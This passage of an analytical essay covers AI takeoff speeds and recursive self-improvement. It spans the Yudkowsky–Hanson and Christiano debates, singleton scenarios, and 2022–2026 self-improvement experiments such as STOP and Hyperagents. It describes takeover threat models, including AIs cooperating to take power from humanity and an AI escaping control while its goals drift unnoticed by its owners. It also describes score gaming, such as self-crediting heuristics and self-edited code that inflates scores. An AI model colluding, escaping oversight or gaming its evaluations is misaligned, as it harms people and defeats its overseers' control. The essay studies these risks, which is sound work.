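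In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. A longer run with a network twice as deep took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program had an Elo rating (the kind used in chess) of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten Lee. The network alone, without search, was rated 3,055.

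AlphaGo Zero played its matches on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, but training it took far more hardware. If a typical game lasts 200 moves, the 4.9 million training games, at 0.4 seconds a move, add up to about 12 years of play. To finish them in three days, DeepMind would have had to run about 1,500 games at a time.

AlphaGo Zero needed almost no ability at the start, so its bootstrapping step was trivial. But people designed its improvement procedure, which stayed the same during each run. DeepMind's researchers took the network design from work on image recognition and retuned the search between the two runs. When they compared designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero could not have made either change itself, because it could improve only at Go.

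The program could also use the rules of the game to try any sequence of moves without a real opponent, and to determine the winner of every finished game without error and with very little computation. During training, a new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it. A version that was no better would pass by luck only about 2 per cent of the time. A company that wants to know whether a new way of training AI is better can't train 400 full-sized models, and it has no agreed formula for a good result. It usually tests the method on small models and hopes that the gains carry over to full-sized ones.

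EURISKO's heuristics could earn a high score by recording themselves as the source of other heuristics' discoveries, but AlphaGo Zero could score well only by winning. Silver and Hassabis hoped to use similar methods on protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. People can also measure success on these problems, though they may need a laboratory.

### What the program showed about local takeoff

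In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. A single laboratory had built it with a simple design, and it played better without the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge and components from many specialised companies were supposed to prevent any one system from racing ahead. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

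Hanson replied that he had never doubted AI could improve quickly at a narrow task. He was asking how fast one system could improve relative to the rest of the world, over a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most useful software still needs complicated combinations of such tools. He thought AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, and he saw no reason to believe it was the last one anyone would need.

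A reader then suggested that a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform would count in Yudkowsky's favour, as would a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence. Language models have since provided much evidence of the second kind, because developers have made them much more capable largely by training similar designs with more data and computing power. But companies add other software around the models, so the finished products have become more complicated.

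AlphaGo Zero's later history supports Hanson on competition. Yudkowsky had suggested that if other groups could not build a similar program, the reason was either Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. In 2018 Facebook released a superhuman Go program based on the methods DeepMind had published. A project that wanted a decisive lead would presumably keep its methods secret, so Facebook's success is weaker evidence that rivals could catch up with such a project.

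### Christiano's case for a gradual path

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI would transform the world before anyone built a system capable of a local takeoff. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will produce it first. AI that is mediocre at improving itself should therefore come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre kind would already be valuable, so companies would use it and the economy would speed up. By the time any project reached its crossover, its rivals and the world's armed forces would have AI that was nearly as good.

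Christiano proposed using world output to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post on the debate, he expected output to double over a full four years before it first doubled within a single year, though he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. His "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above anything the world economy has achieved. AI would also have large effects earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

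Go does not fit this pattern well, but it may not be a fair test. Few people were spending much money on Go programs before DeepMind began, and a program slightly worse than the champion had little commercial value. Christiano's argument applies better to AI research, where many companies compete and even a modest improvement can save them a lot of money.

Yudkowsky's example of humans and chimpanzees is a more serious challenge. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so there were easy gains to make, and progress was fast, once selection began to favour the abilities that technology requires. But AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should not leave such large gains untouched for long. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that developers know which abilities to aim for.

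Christiano's argument also depends on the slightly worse version being almost as good, which could be false near a threshold. With Yudkowsky's multiplication factor *k*, an AI multiplies the effect of its developers' work by 1/(1 − *k*). If the leading project has a *k* of 0.6 and its rival has 0.5, the multipliers are 2.5 and 2, so the leader gets 25 per cent more from the same work. If they have 0.98 and 0.95, the multipliers are 50 and 20, so the leader gets two and a half times as much, even though the difference in *k* is smaller. Steady progress in *k* can therefore widen the gap between projects, although it also gives both of them plenty of useful AI before the gap becomes large.

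### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether self-improvement needed a single AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as one mind that pursues goals. He started from the fact that people produce AI systems through research and development and use them to perform tasks.

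Drexler set out the argument briefly in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in January 2019. Research and development consists of many tasks, and developers can automate them one by one. As they do, AI technology helps to improve AI technology. The eventual result is "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can together perform any task and develop new services as needed. In his view, this ability to develop new services is itself general intelligence.

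For example, one system might suggest changes to a training method, while another writes the code, a third prepares the data and a fourth tests the results. An engineer could then use the improved method to train better versions of all four. Each round would make the next more productive, but no system improves itself or needs any goal beyond finishing its task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary of the report, Shah (2019) explained that on this model an intelligence explosion would happen before anyone built a single, all-purpose agent.

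In Drexler's model, the bootstrapping step is spread over many tasks. No single system has to acquire every research ability, because people do whatever the services cannot yet do. A company that lacks a service can buy it, much as Hall thought an AI should buy its chips. If the best services come from different suppliers, every customer can improve at about the same rate, and an agent built later would face a world that already has superhuman services.

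However, the model does not require different companies to own the services. One company could develop all four systems in the example and refuse to sell any of them. This is easier to imagine now that a single language model can write code, prepare data and judge results, because the company with the best model may be ahead in many services at once. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models were very different from anything he had expected, but he thought his account of how people would develop and organise AI still fitted well. It describes how AI research could be automated without a self-improving agent, but leaves open who would control the results.

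### How a lead can grow on a gradual path

Christiano's test has the same gap, because world output can double smoothly while most of the gains go to one project. Suppose output rises from 100 to 200 over four years, and a company that started with almost nothing produces 60 of the additional 100. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, but the company now produces 30 per cent of world output.

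In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed that Christiano was right and that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer everyone else, but he thought it might have been enough since industry began to change weapons quickly. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster again, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. Leads of that length are common in technology. The leader would only need to stay the same number of months ahead as progress sped up, without making a sudden breakthrough.

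For example, suppose a rival always has the abilities the leader had four months earlier. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.26 times (2^(4/12)) as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 16 times (2⁴) as capable. The rival is still four months behind, and it is improving as fast as the leader was four months earlier.

Kokotajlo later reviewed his own post and wrote that one of its key arguments had an important flaw. The calculation above assumes that faster progress does not shorten the lag, which may be false. Part of the lag is the time a rival needs to repeat the leader's research. If AI makes research 12 times as fast for everyone, a rival could repeat four months of it in about ten days, and the leader would still be only 1.26 times as capable. Other parts of the lag, such as waiting for chips or a power supply, might take as long as before.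 The table gives the leader's advantage under three assumptions, each starting from a four-month lag when ability doubles every year.

| Ability doubles every | The whole lag stays fixed | One month stays fixed and the rest shrinks | The whole lag shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.26 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 2.4 times | 1.26 times |

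The lag could also grow. If the leader keeps its best AI for its own use, only the leader's research speeds up, and the rival has to do the same work with weaker tools. Theft or a departing employee could instead shrink the lag, by giving the rival in a day what would have taken months to discover. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest if the leader can keep its methods secret and the rival is waiting for something that better AI can't speed up.

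An advantage of 16 times may not be decisive either. If 20 rivals of equal size joined forces, they would have more capability than the leader. The advantage might also be brief. Suppose the monthly doublings last only two months before the leader reaches some limit. Its advantage then peaks at about 4.5 times and disappears when the rival reaches the same limit four months later. To form a singleton, the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

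### Singletons by agreement

A project that cannot defeat its rivals might still combine with them. Suppose five projects each control a fifth of the world's most capable AI. None could overpower the other four, but if three merge, they control 60 per cent. The remaining two then have a reason to join while they can still get good terms. The spillover that prevents any one project from pulling ahead may also make mergers easier, because similar systems are easier to combine.

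OpenAI made a limited promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If another project that cared about safety and shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Keeping this promise would be harder than making it, because OpenAI would have to decide that its rival was ahead and could be trusted. To become a singleton, a merged project would also need some way to deal with governments.

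Governments could form a singleton by putting the most capable AI under an international body. The body would have to be strong enough to stop any member that broke the agreement, so a treaty that countries could leave freely would not create a singleton. A gradual path would give governments more time to see the danger and negotiate. But more of them might have powerful AI by then, and each would have to give up some control over it. Even in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Stalin rejected the American plan to put them under international control.

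A singleton might also come from an agreement between AIs. Suppose that two equally strong AIs are competing for resources worth 100 units, and that a war would destroy 20 of them. Each AI has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so it can expect 40 on average from fighting. Both would do better by agreeing to take 50 each, but either might break the agreement later if it became stronger. They could solve this by jointly building a third AI to enforce the terms. If no one could resist the third AI, it would be a singleton. Each side would need to check the third AI's aims and make sure that the other had not hidden any weapons. Checking aims is very hard for systems like today's neural networks, because developers cannot read a network's aims directly.

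Such an agreement would not necessarily include people. In a 2023 online discussion of Hanson's views, one participant thought it quite plausible that several competing groups would have superhuman AI, but expected the AIs to cooperate in taking power from humanity. The participant compared them to the European colonial powers, which often fought one another while they conquered everyone else. People would then be in much the same position as under a single AI, even if the AIs kept bargaining among themselves. But the colonial powers were all run by humans with similar institutions, and AIs working for rival owners might have less in common.

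### Whether AI research comes early or late

In a 2022 post, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI might become able to design technology that could kill everyone before it understood itself well enough to improve itself. Over the previous decade, he had come to believe that people might stumble into building such an AI without knowing how it worked. In a later comment, he added that self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque network. He still thought it plausible that an early general AI would become much more capable by working on its own design.

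This differed considerably from the seed AI that Yudkowsky planned in 2001, which had to understand its own design before it could take off. It also gives another route to a decisive strategic advantage. If an AI were good enough at weapons research, its owner could gain the advantage while people were still doing most of the work of improving the AI.

Christiano answered that Soares had left out the main disagreement, which was about the order in which AI would master different tasks. Improving AI is one of many tasks that people do, so if AI became about as good as people at everything, it would surpass them at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work. In practice, it would surpass them at different tasks at different times. Christiano guessed, with 50 per cent confidence, that AI would surpass people at between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research.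 Even within AI research, people would still add value in some areas while AI took over others, so progress would accelerate over years.

Christiano contrasted this with the picture he found in Yudkowsky's older writing, where an early AI runs out of easy gains until a single innovation raises *k* above 1. The world looks fairly normal until that day, and other projects can't use the AI's improvements. Christiano thought that each new tool for automating programming made this scenario less likely. The models that write code had no special sense for it, and had learned to program in much the same style as people, with the same tools.

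Christiano also denied that a *k* of 1 was an important threshold. People already use technology to develop better technology, so he thought *k* was above 1 long before any takeoff, while progress was still slow by human standards. AI would speed up a process that already sustained itself. This is plausible for the world as a whole, but the singleton scenario depends on when a single company's *k* passes 1.

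To make his view testable, Christiano predicted that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His middle estimate was about a trillion. He also expected the most impressive systems to come from large laboratories that spent at least hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. Christiano expected single innovations to make AI 2 to 10 times as efficient. A reader objected that an AI with expert knowledge of neuroscience, chips and learning theory might combine them to make AI 100 times as efficient. Christiano replied that AI would develop such improvements slightly faster than people before it developed them radically faster.

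Soares did not think his expectations depended much on self-improvement. He expected AI to pass thresholds like the one that separated human ancestors from chimpanzees, which did not require anyone to redesign a brain. He conceded that he or Yudkowsky had probably confused such thresholds with the one for self-improvement. When Christiano asked whether anything in machine learning behaved this way, another participant argued that one general ability had let humans develop all the sciences within a few centuries, so AI might also gain all the sciences at once.

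The order in which AI becomes able to do different tasks determines how advanced the rest of the world's technology is when the first project automates AI research. If AI research comes early, the leading project could accelerate while other industries and armies still used older technology. If it comes late, the project's opponents would already be using very capable AI. Programming did come early, which counts somewhat against Christiano, but AI research also requires choosing worthwhile problems and interpreting confusing results.

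### Hanson's conditions for a local takeoff

In 2023 Hanson asked his Twitter followers what they feared most from AI, and most who replied chose a local takeoff. He thought the chance of one was much less than 1 per cent, because it would require all of the following.

- An AI that is trying to improve itself finds a method far faster than any before it.
- The method works across a very wide range of tasks and continues to work through many orders of magnitude of improvement.
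- The project keeps this powerful method secret for a long time.
- The AI becomes an agent that acts on its own goals, when its owners had been using it as a tool.
- Its goals change radically as it grows.
- The owners, who have every reason to test and monitor such a profitable system, fail to notice.

Hanson argued that abrupt advances, broadly useful advances and long-kept secrets are each rare in the history of technology, and that all three together are rarer still. A reader answered that an abrupt advance would probably also be broad in this case, because an ability to improve AI would lead to rapid gains in many fields. If each of the three had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be 0.1 per cent. If an abrupt advance in AI research instead had a 60 per cent chance of being broad, the chance of all three would rise to 0.6 per cent. That is still small, but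 the chances of the other conditions would reduce it further only if the danger were an AI that escapes its owners' control.

A government with an obedient AI could form a singleton without the last three conditions, since it would know what the AI was doing and approve of it. On Kokotajlo's path, the government would not need an abrupt advance either, as long as its lead lasted while progress sped up. It would still need to keep its methods secret from rivals, unless they had agreed to join it.

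## Experiments on what a model needs before it can improve itself, 2022 to 2026

Hanson's list of conditions for a local takeoff starts with an AI that is trying to improve itself. Language models are now good enough that researchers can let them try this on a small scale. None of the experiments has produced anything like a takeoff, but in some of them two models had the same chance to improve and only one was able to.

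A system built around a language model has two main parts that it might change. The weights are the numbers inside the neural network, which hold what the model has learned. The scaffold is an ordinary program that sends the model prompts, lets it use tools and combines its answers. Changing the weights can give a model new skills but requires training. Changing the scaffold takes fewer resources and mostly helps the model make better use of skills it already has.

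STaR, a method from 2022, changed the model's weights. The model wrote out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. It could then solve harder problems and learn from those. The researchers checked only the final answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, points out that this lets through faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

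### A program that improves itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could improve its own scaffold. They wrote a short program, the seed improver, that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts the model for several better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. The improver is itself code, so it can also work on itself.

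For this it needs a score for improvers. The researchers used the average score of the solutions that an improver produces:

*û*(*I*) = average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)) over a set of tasks,

where *I* is the improver, *s* is a first attempt at a task, *u* is the task's scoring rule and *L* is the language model. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code to raise this average:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

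The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. The solver sees ten-bit strings, each with a label that shows whether a hidden selection of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the solver has to predict the labels of new strings. The researchers chose the puzzle because it is difficult, quick to score and less well known than most, so the model was less likely to have seen a solution online.

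With OpenAI's GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. An improver from the fourth round also beat the seed improver on five other tasks without further changes. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, the seed improver scored 21 per cent and the later one 75 per cent, but on a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the score rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent.

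With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3 per cent. With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 scored higher on the puzzle than GPT-4, 65 per cent to 61, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 also proposed reasonable ideas for better improvers, but it implemented them too simply or incorrectly. Some of its changes, such as randomly replacing text in a few lines, did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver. In some runs, the selected improver returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped.

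These models are several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the comparison still identifies the missing ability fairly precisely. GPT-3.5 needed the ability to write longer programs without breaking them, which is much less than general intelligence. However, a comparison of three models can't show whether the improvement between them is gradual or has a sharp threshold.

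Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself did not change. They also did not think its scaffolds were better than those of human experts. Many of the strategies it proposed, such as genetic algorithms, are standard in computer science, and it had presumably learned them from human writing. People also had to supply a scoring rule, and one early version mistakenly gave an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent to a program that returned its predictions in an unexpected format. A system that can change its own code can raise its score without getting better at anything, as with EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic.

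### Generating and verifying

A model that could judge its own work reliably would not need an answer key to improve. This may be possible when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with a crossword. The useful measure is how much a model's results improve when it discards the answers it judges to be wrong.

Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are right. Its checker accepts a share *s* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share that is right is then

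*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6, this is 0.6, so training on the accepted answers should help. Filtering has no effect if *s* and *f* are equal, and makes the answers worse if *f* is larger.

Song and colleagues measured this gap in *Mind the Gap* (2024). The table gives some of their results for Qwen-1.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on simple mathematical word problems. The figures are percentages, relative to how much room each model had to improve.

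| Parameters (billions) | Model picks "correct" or "incorrect" directly | Model reasons in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.62 | −0.07 |
| 1.8 | 2.36 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 2.26 |
| 7 | 7.46 | 3.98 |
| 14 | −6.09 | 1.79 |
| 32 | −2.30 | 3.07 |
| 72 | 4.61 | 3.43 |

The smallest model gained nothing by checking its own work, so it could not have started to improve in this way. The next three gained more as they got larger. But the 14-billion-parameter model did worse when it filtered its answers by a direct verdict, and better when it reasoned first. Verifying is therefore a separate skill that does not simply grow with size and also depends on training. A next-generation model, Qwen-2, had the same 0.5 billion parameters as the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, but it had a gap of 3.01 per cent on the direct check because its developers had trained it differently.

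Even a useful checker may soon stop helping. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and its checker always catches 20 of the wrong answers and always misses the other 30. Training on the accepted answers raises the share of right answers from 50 to 62.5 per cent. After that, every remaining mistake is one the checker accepts, so more rounds change nothing.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes two studies in which a system could not tell a real improvement from an apparent one, the problem Good described in 1959. In one, a model was trained against itself, and its own judge accepted more and more of its outputs, although their true accuracy did not change. In the other, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never managed the task.

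### What reinforcement learning can add

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the behaviour that led to right answers more common. The method can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, because training can't reward behaviour that never occurs.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same training to two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen reached an accuracy of about 60 per cent, while Llama levelled off at about 30 per cent.

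Before the training, Qwen already tended to check its results and to go back when an approach failed, while Llama rarely did either. The researchers therefore showed Llama examples of reasoning with these habits, written by a stronger model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Examples that had the right habits but reached wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama had mainly needed the habits.

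This is the clearest case of a missing ability that blocks self-improvement. In the notation of the bootstrapping step, a small amount of outside help, *h*, given once, raised Llama to a level where its own gains, *g*(*a*), were large. But the experiment used only one simple game and two small models. It also suggests that such a gap may be easy to close, since a rival project would need only a file of suitable examples.

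Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that current methods mostly do not. They let models try each problem one or more times, before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given many.

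Both results can be true at once, because training can make a model more reliable on average while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a model might solve each of two problems in 5 per cent of its attempts. With 100 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve both. If training then raises its success rate to 80 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average with one attempt per problem rises to 40 per cent, but even with 100 attempts it can solve only one of the two.

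Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on many kinds of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual, and took measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt. The range of problems it could solve grew most on tasks where the original had been weak.

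These results conflict less than they seem to. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has about one chance in 4,000 of solving it in 256 attempts, so a test of that size will nearly always miss the ability. Training with ten million attempts would produce the solution about ten times and could reinforce it. Whether a model has the ability to begin with therefore depends partly on how many attempts its developers can run. This favours projects with a lot of computing power, because they can start from weaker abilities.

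In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the human-made problems as well. The model writes a small program, hides some detail, such as its input or output, and tries to work out what is missing. A computer then runs the program to check the answer. Average scores on programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

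The stronger models gained more, as in STOP. If this continued at every size, better models would also be better at improving themselves, as the argument for an intelligence explosion assumes. But three models from one family are limited evidence for that, and each started with what it had learned from human text. AlphaGo Zero did start with random weights, but it only had to learn Go.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

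The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applied this kind of trial and error to a program that writes programs. It is named after Schmidhuber's design but relies on tests instead of proofs. The system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model with a scaffold that lets it read and edit files. The agent edits a copy of its own scaffold, and the system scores the new version on programming tasks and keeps both versions in an archive. The system then picks the next agent to modify from the archive. It is more likely to choose agents that score well and have few working descendants, so an unusual version can still lead to improvements later.

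The machine does not alter the language model, the tests, the rule for picking agents, or the component that uses past failures to determine what the agent should improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 80 rounds the machine's score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The trade-press article *Beyond Superintelligence* reports a rise from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real software projects.

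The machine becomes better at improving itself only because it is tested on programming and modifies itself by programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at editing its scaffold. *Hyperagents* addresses this by putting the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in the same editable program, so the agent can rewrite its own improvement procedure.

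Jenny Zhang and her co-authors tried this on two tasks outside programming. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes the reward function, the formula used to score a simulated four-legged robot's behavior during training. The table gives the median test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from five runs of 100 rounds each.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
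|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent's score of zero on paper review is misleading because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to present an answer properly. The difference between *Hyperagents* and the version that people adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The self-editing system seems to have saved its designers some work without clearly doing better than they could.

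The researchers also tested whether the system had become better at making improvements in general. They held the starting agent's improvement procedure fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median score stayed at zero. Agents that had developed on paper review and robot design produced much better graders, also in 50 rounds. The benefit came almost entirely from the transferred improvement procedure, which had acquired features such as a lasting memory and a record of what had worked.

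This is good evidence that a system can learn to get better at improving itself. It is much weaker evidence that the process could continue for long, because the language model did not change and each run was short. Jenny Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Other systems from 2026 split the work in similar ways, again without changing the model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) mentions AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that also help on separate tests. In MetaSkill-Evolve, a fast loop improves skills for particular tasks while a slow loop improves a more general skill that guides the process. These systems are exceptions, since the part that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program, according to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026).

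Some of the reported gains may also come from extra computing time. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which automatic changes to the scaffold did not consistently beat giving the unchanged system more computing time per problem, with the same budget and feedback for both. The changes also carried over poorly to new tasks.

Few studies are designed to rule this out. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22 per cent of those 90 repeated the whole process and independently evaluated at least two of the repeats. A claim that the improvement procedure itself has got better needs a stricter test, in which the old and new procedures start from the same system and use the same budget. Of 26 studies that made this claim, four ran such a test. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence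 that self-modifying systems can end up with higher scores, but much weaker evidence that these systems become better at improving themselves.

### Five levels of self-improvement

An AI might also change the training run. In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere released a preprint called *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which sorts systems by how much of their own improvement they control. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at Level 1 carries out procedures that engineers have designed. At the next level, it starts to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it also decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At Level 5, it keeps refining the methods it uses to improve AI.

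The preprint counts only improvements that last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems, which excludes a chatbot correcting one answer. It predicts that software engineering will move through the levels sooner than robotics or scientific discovery, but gives no dates. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes robots that store reusable skills and places its own system at the first three levels.

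The scale measures how much a system is free to decide, not how well it decides. In STOP, GPT-3.5 had the same freedom as GPT-4 to rewrite its improver, but made the improver worse. A company could move a model from Level 1 to Level 5 in an afternoon by removing restrictions, and the model might then improve more slowly than it did with engineers in charge. The levels are useful for describing which decisions people have handed over, but a system's level is little evidence of whether it has passed through the bootstrapping step.

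Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes that the preprint has not been peer reviewed. It also describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran four rounds on a model with 30 billion parameters, too few to show whether the gains would continue. CNA reports a broader claim from the researchers behind the Chinese model MiniMax 2.7, who said it could update its memory and build complex skills while it ran reinforcement learning experiments, and that this experience fed back into its learning. This self-reported account does not separate the model's contribution from that of its engineers.

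### A proposed threshold of self-reference

A more ambitious proposal is that a system must be able to model itself before it can keep improving. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) starts from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s, he thought there was a critical size for machines that build other machines. Below that size, a machine can build only something simpler than itself, while above it, a machine can build something equally or more complex. His self-copying machine carried a description of its own design, which it both followed to build the copy and duplicated to pass on.

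The corresponding result for programs is Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable way *f* of turning one program into another that works on all programs, there is some program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does:

φ*ₑ* ≃ φ*_f*₍*ₑ*₎,

where φ stands for what a program computes. Jiang Zhang and his co-authors choose an *f* that does three things to a program. It simulates the program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code accordingly. The theorem then guarantees that some program does all this to itself. They call the ability to simulate oneself introspection, and they conjecture that only a system with this structure can go on improving itself without human help.

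The theorem is not enough to prove the conjecture. A one-line program can print its own code, so self-reference alone requires hardly any ability. The hard parts are evaluating the result and choosing a good modification. The proof assumes procedures for both, and does not require the modification to be an improvement. Jiang Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that introspection is necessary within their formal model.

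A real system also probably does not need a complete model of itself, since engineers improve neural networks without understanding the individual weights. The agents in *Hyperagents* can read their scaffold as a set of files but have no information about the weights of the model they use, and they still improved. Jiang Zhang and his co-authors would call this partial self-modification, which is fair, but that label does not establish how far a partial method can go.

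They review studies of self-knowledge in language models. Larger models are better at judging whether their answers are right. One study found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model trained on examples of that behaviour does, which suggests some private access to its own workings. Another, covering 21 models, found no such advantage when models reported their own grammatical judgements. They conclude that current models have fragments of self-knowledge, or "quasi-introspection", but have not been shown to cross the threshold.

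The review does not show that a threshold exists, and its authors say they did not intend it as a test of their theory. They point out that most attempts at self-improvement level off, but unreliable checking would explain this equally well. So would model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose variety. The authors treat model collapse as a separate problem. A real test would compare systems that differ in how well they model themselves but have the same programming skill and quality of feedback. If systems below some level of self-knowledge stopped improving while those above it continued, the conjecture would have some support.

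### What came from outside

People or stronger models supplied some of the necessary abilities in all the main experiments.

| Experiment | What the system could change | What it received from outside |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | A trained language model, tasks and scoring rules |
| Countdown training with Llama | The model's weights | A check on the arithmetic, and examples of checking and backtracking |
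| *Absolute Zero* | The model's weights and its practice problems | A trained language model, the types of problem and a computer to run the programs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | A trained language model, the tests, the rule for picking agents and advice on what to improve |
| *Hyperagents* | The agent's scaffold and its improvement procedure | A trained language model, the tests and the rule for picking agents |

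None of the systems had to decide what was worth improving, and all had a test that someone else had designed. Yang, a researcher, told Der Spiegel (2026) that the same is true of current AI development in general. In his view, a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that goal into smaller tasks itself. People still choose which part of the code to improve, and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

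*RSI-Env* (2026) makes it possible to study what a model needs to improve itself by giving it less help in each successive setting. In the easiest, the system has a named benchmark to improve on and receives scores as it works. A harder setting names only a general capability, so the system must find a suitable problem and its own evidence of progress. In the hardest, it must also choose the research direction. A separate final test measures the result in every setting. A model that improves only in the easiest setting would lack judgement about research more than skill at carrying it out.

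Rivals can copy a published scaffold or set of examples. The code for *Hyperagents* is public, and its experiments used commercial language models without access to their weights. A company that trains such a model can also apply the same methods to the weights, but outsiders who pay to use the model cannot. So if the most valuable improvements are in scaffolds, they should spread quickly, but improvements to a private model's weights would be much easier to keep from rivals.

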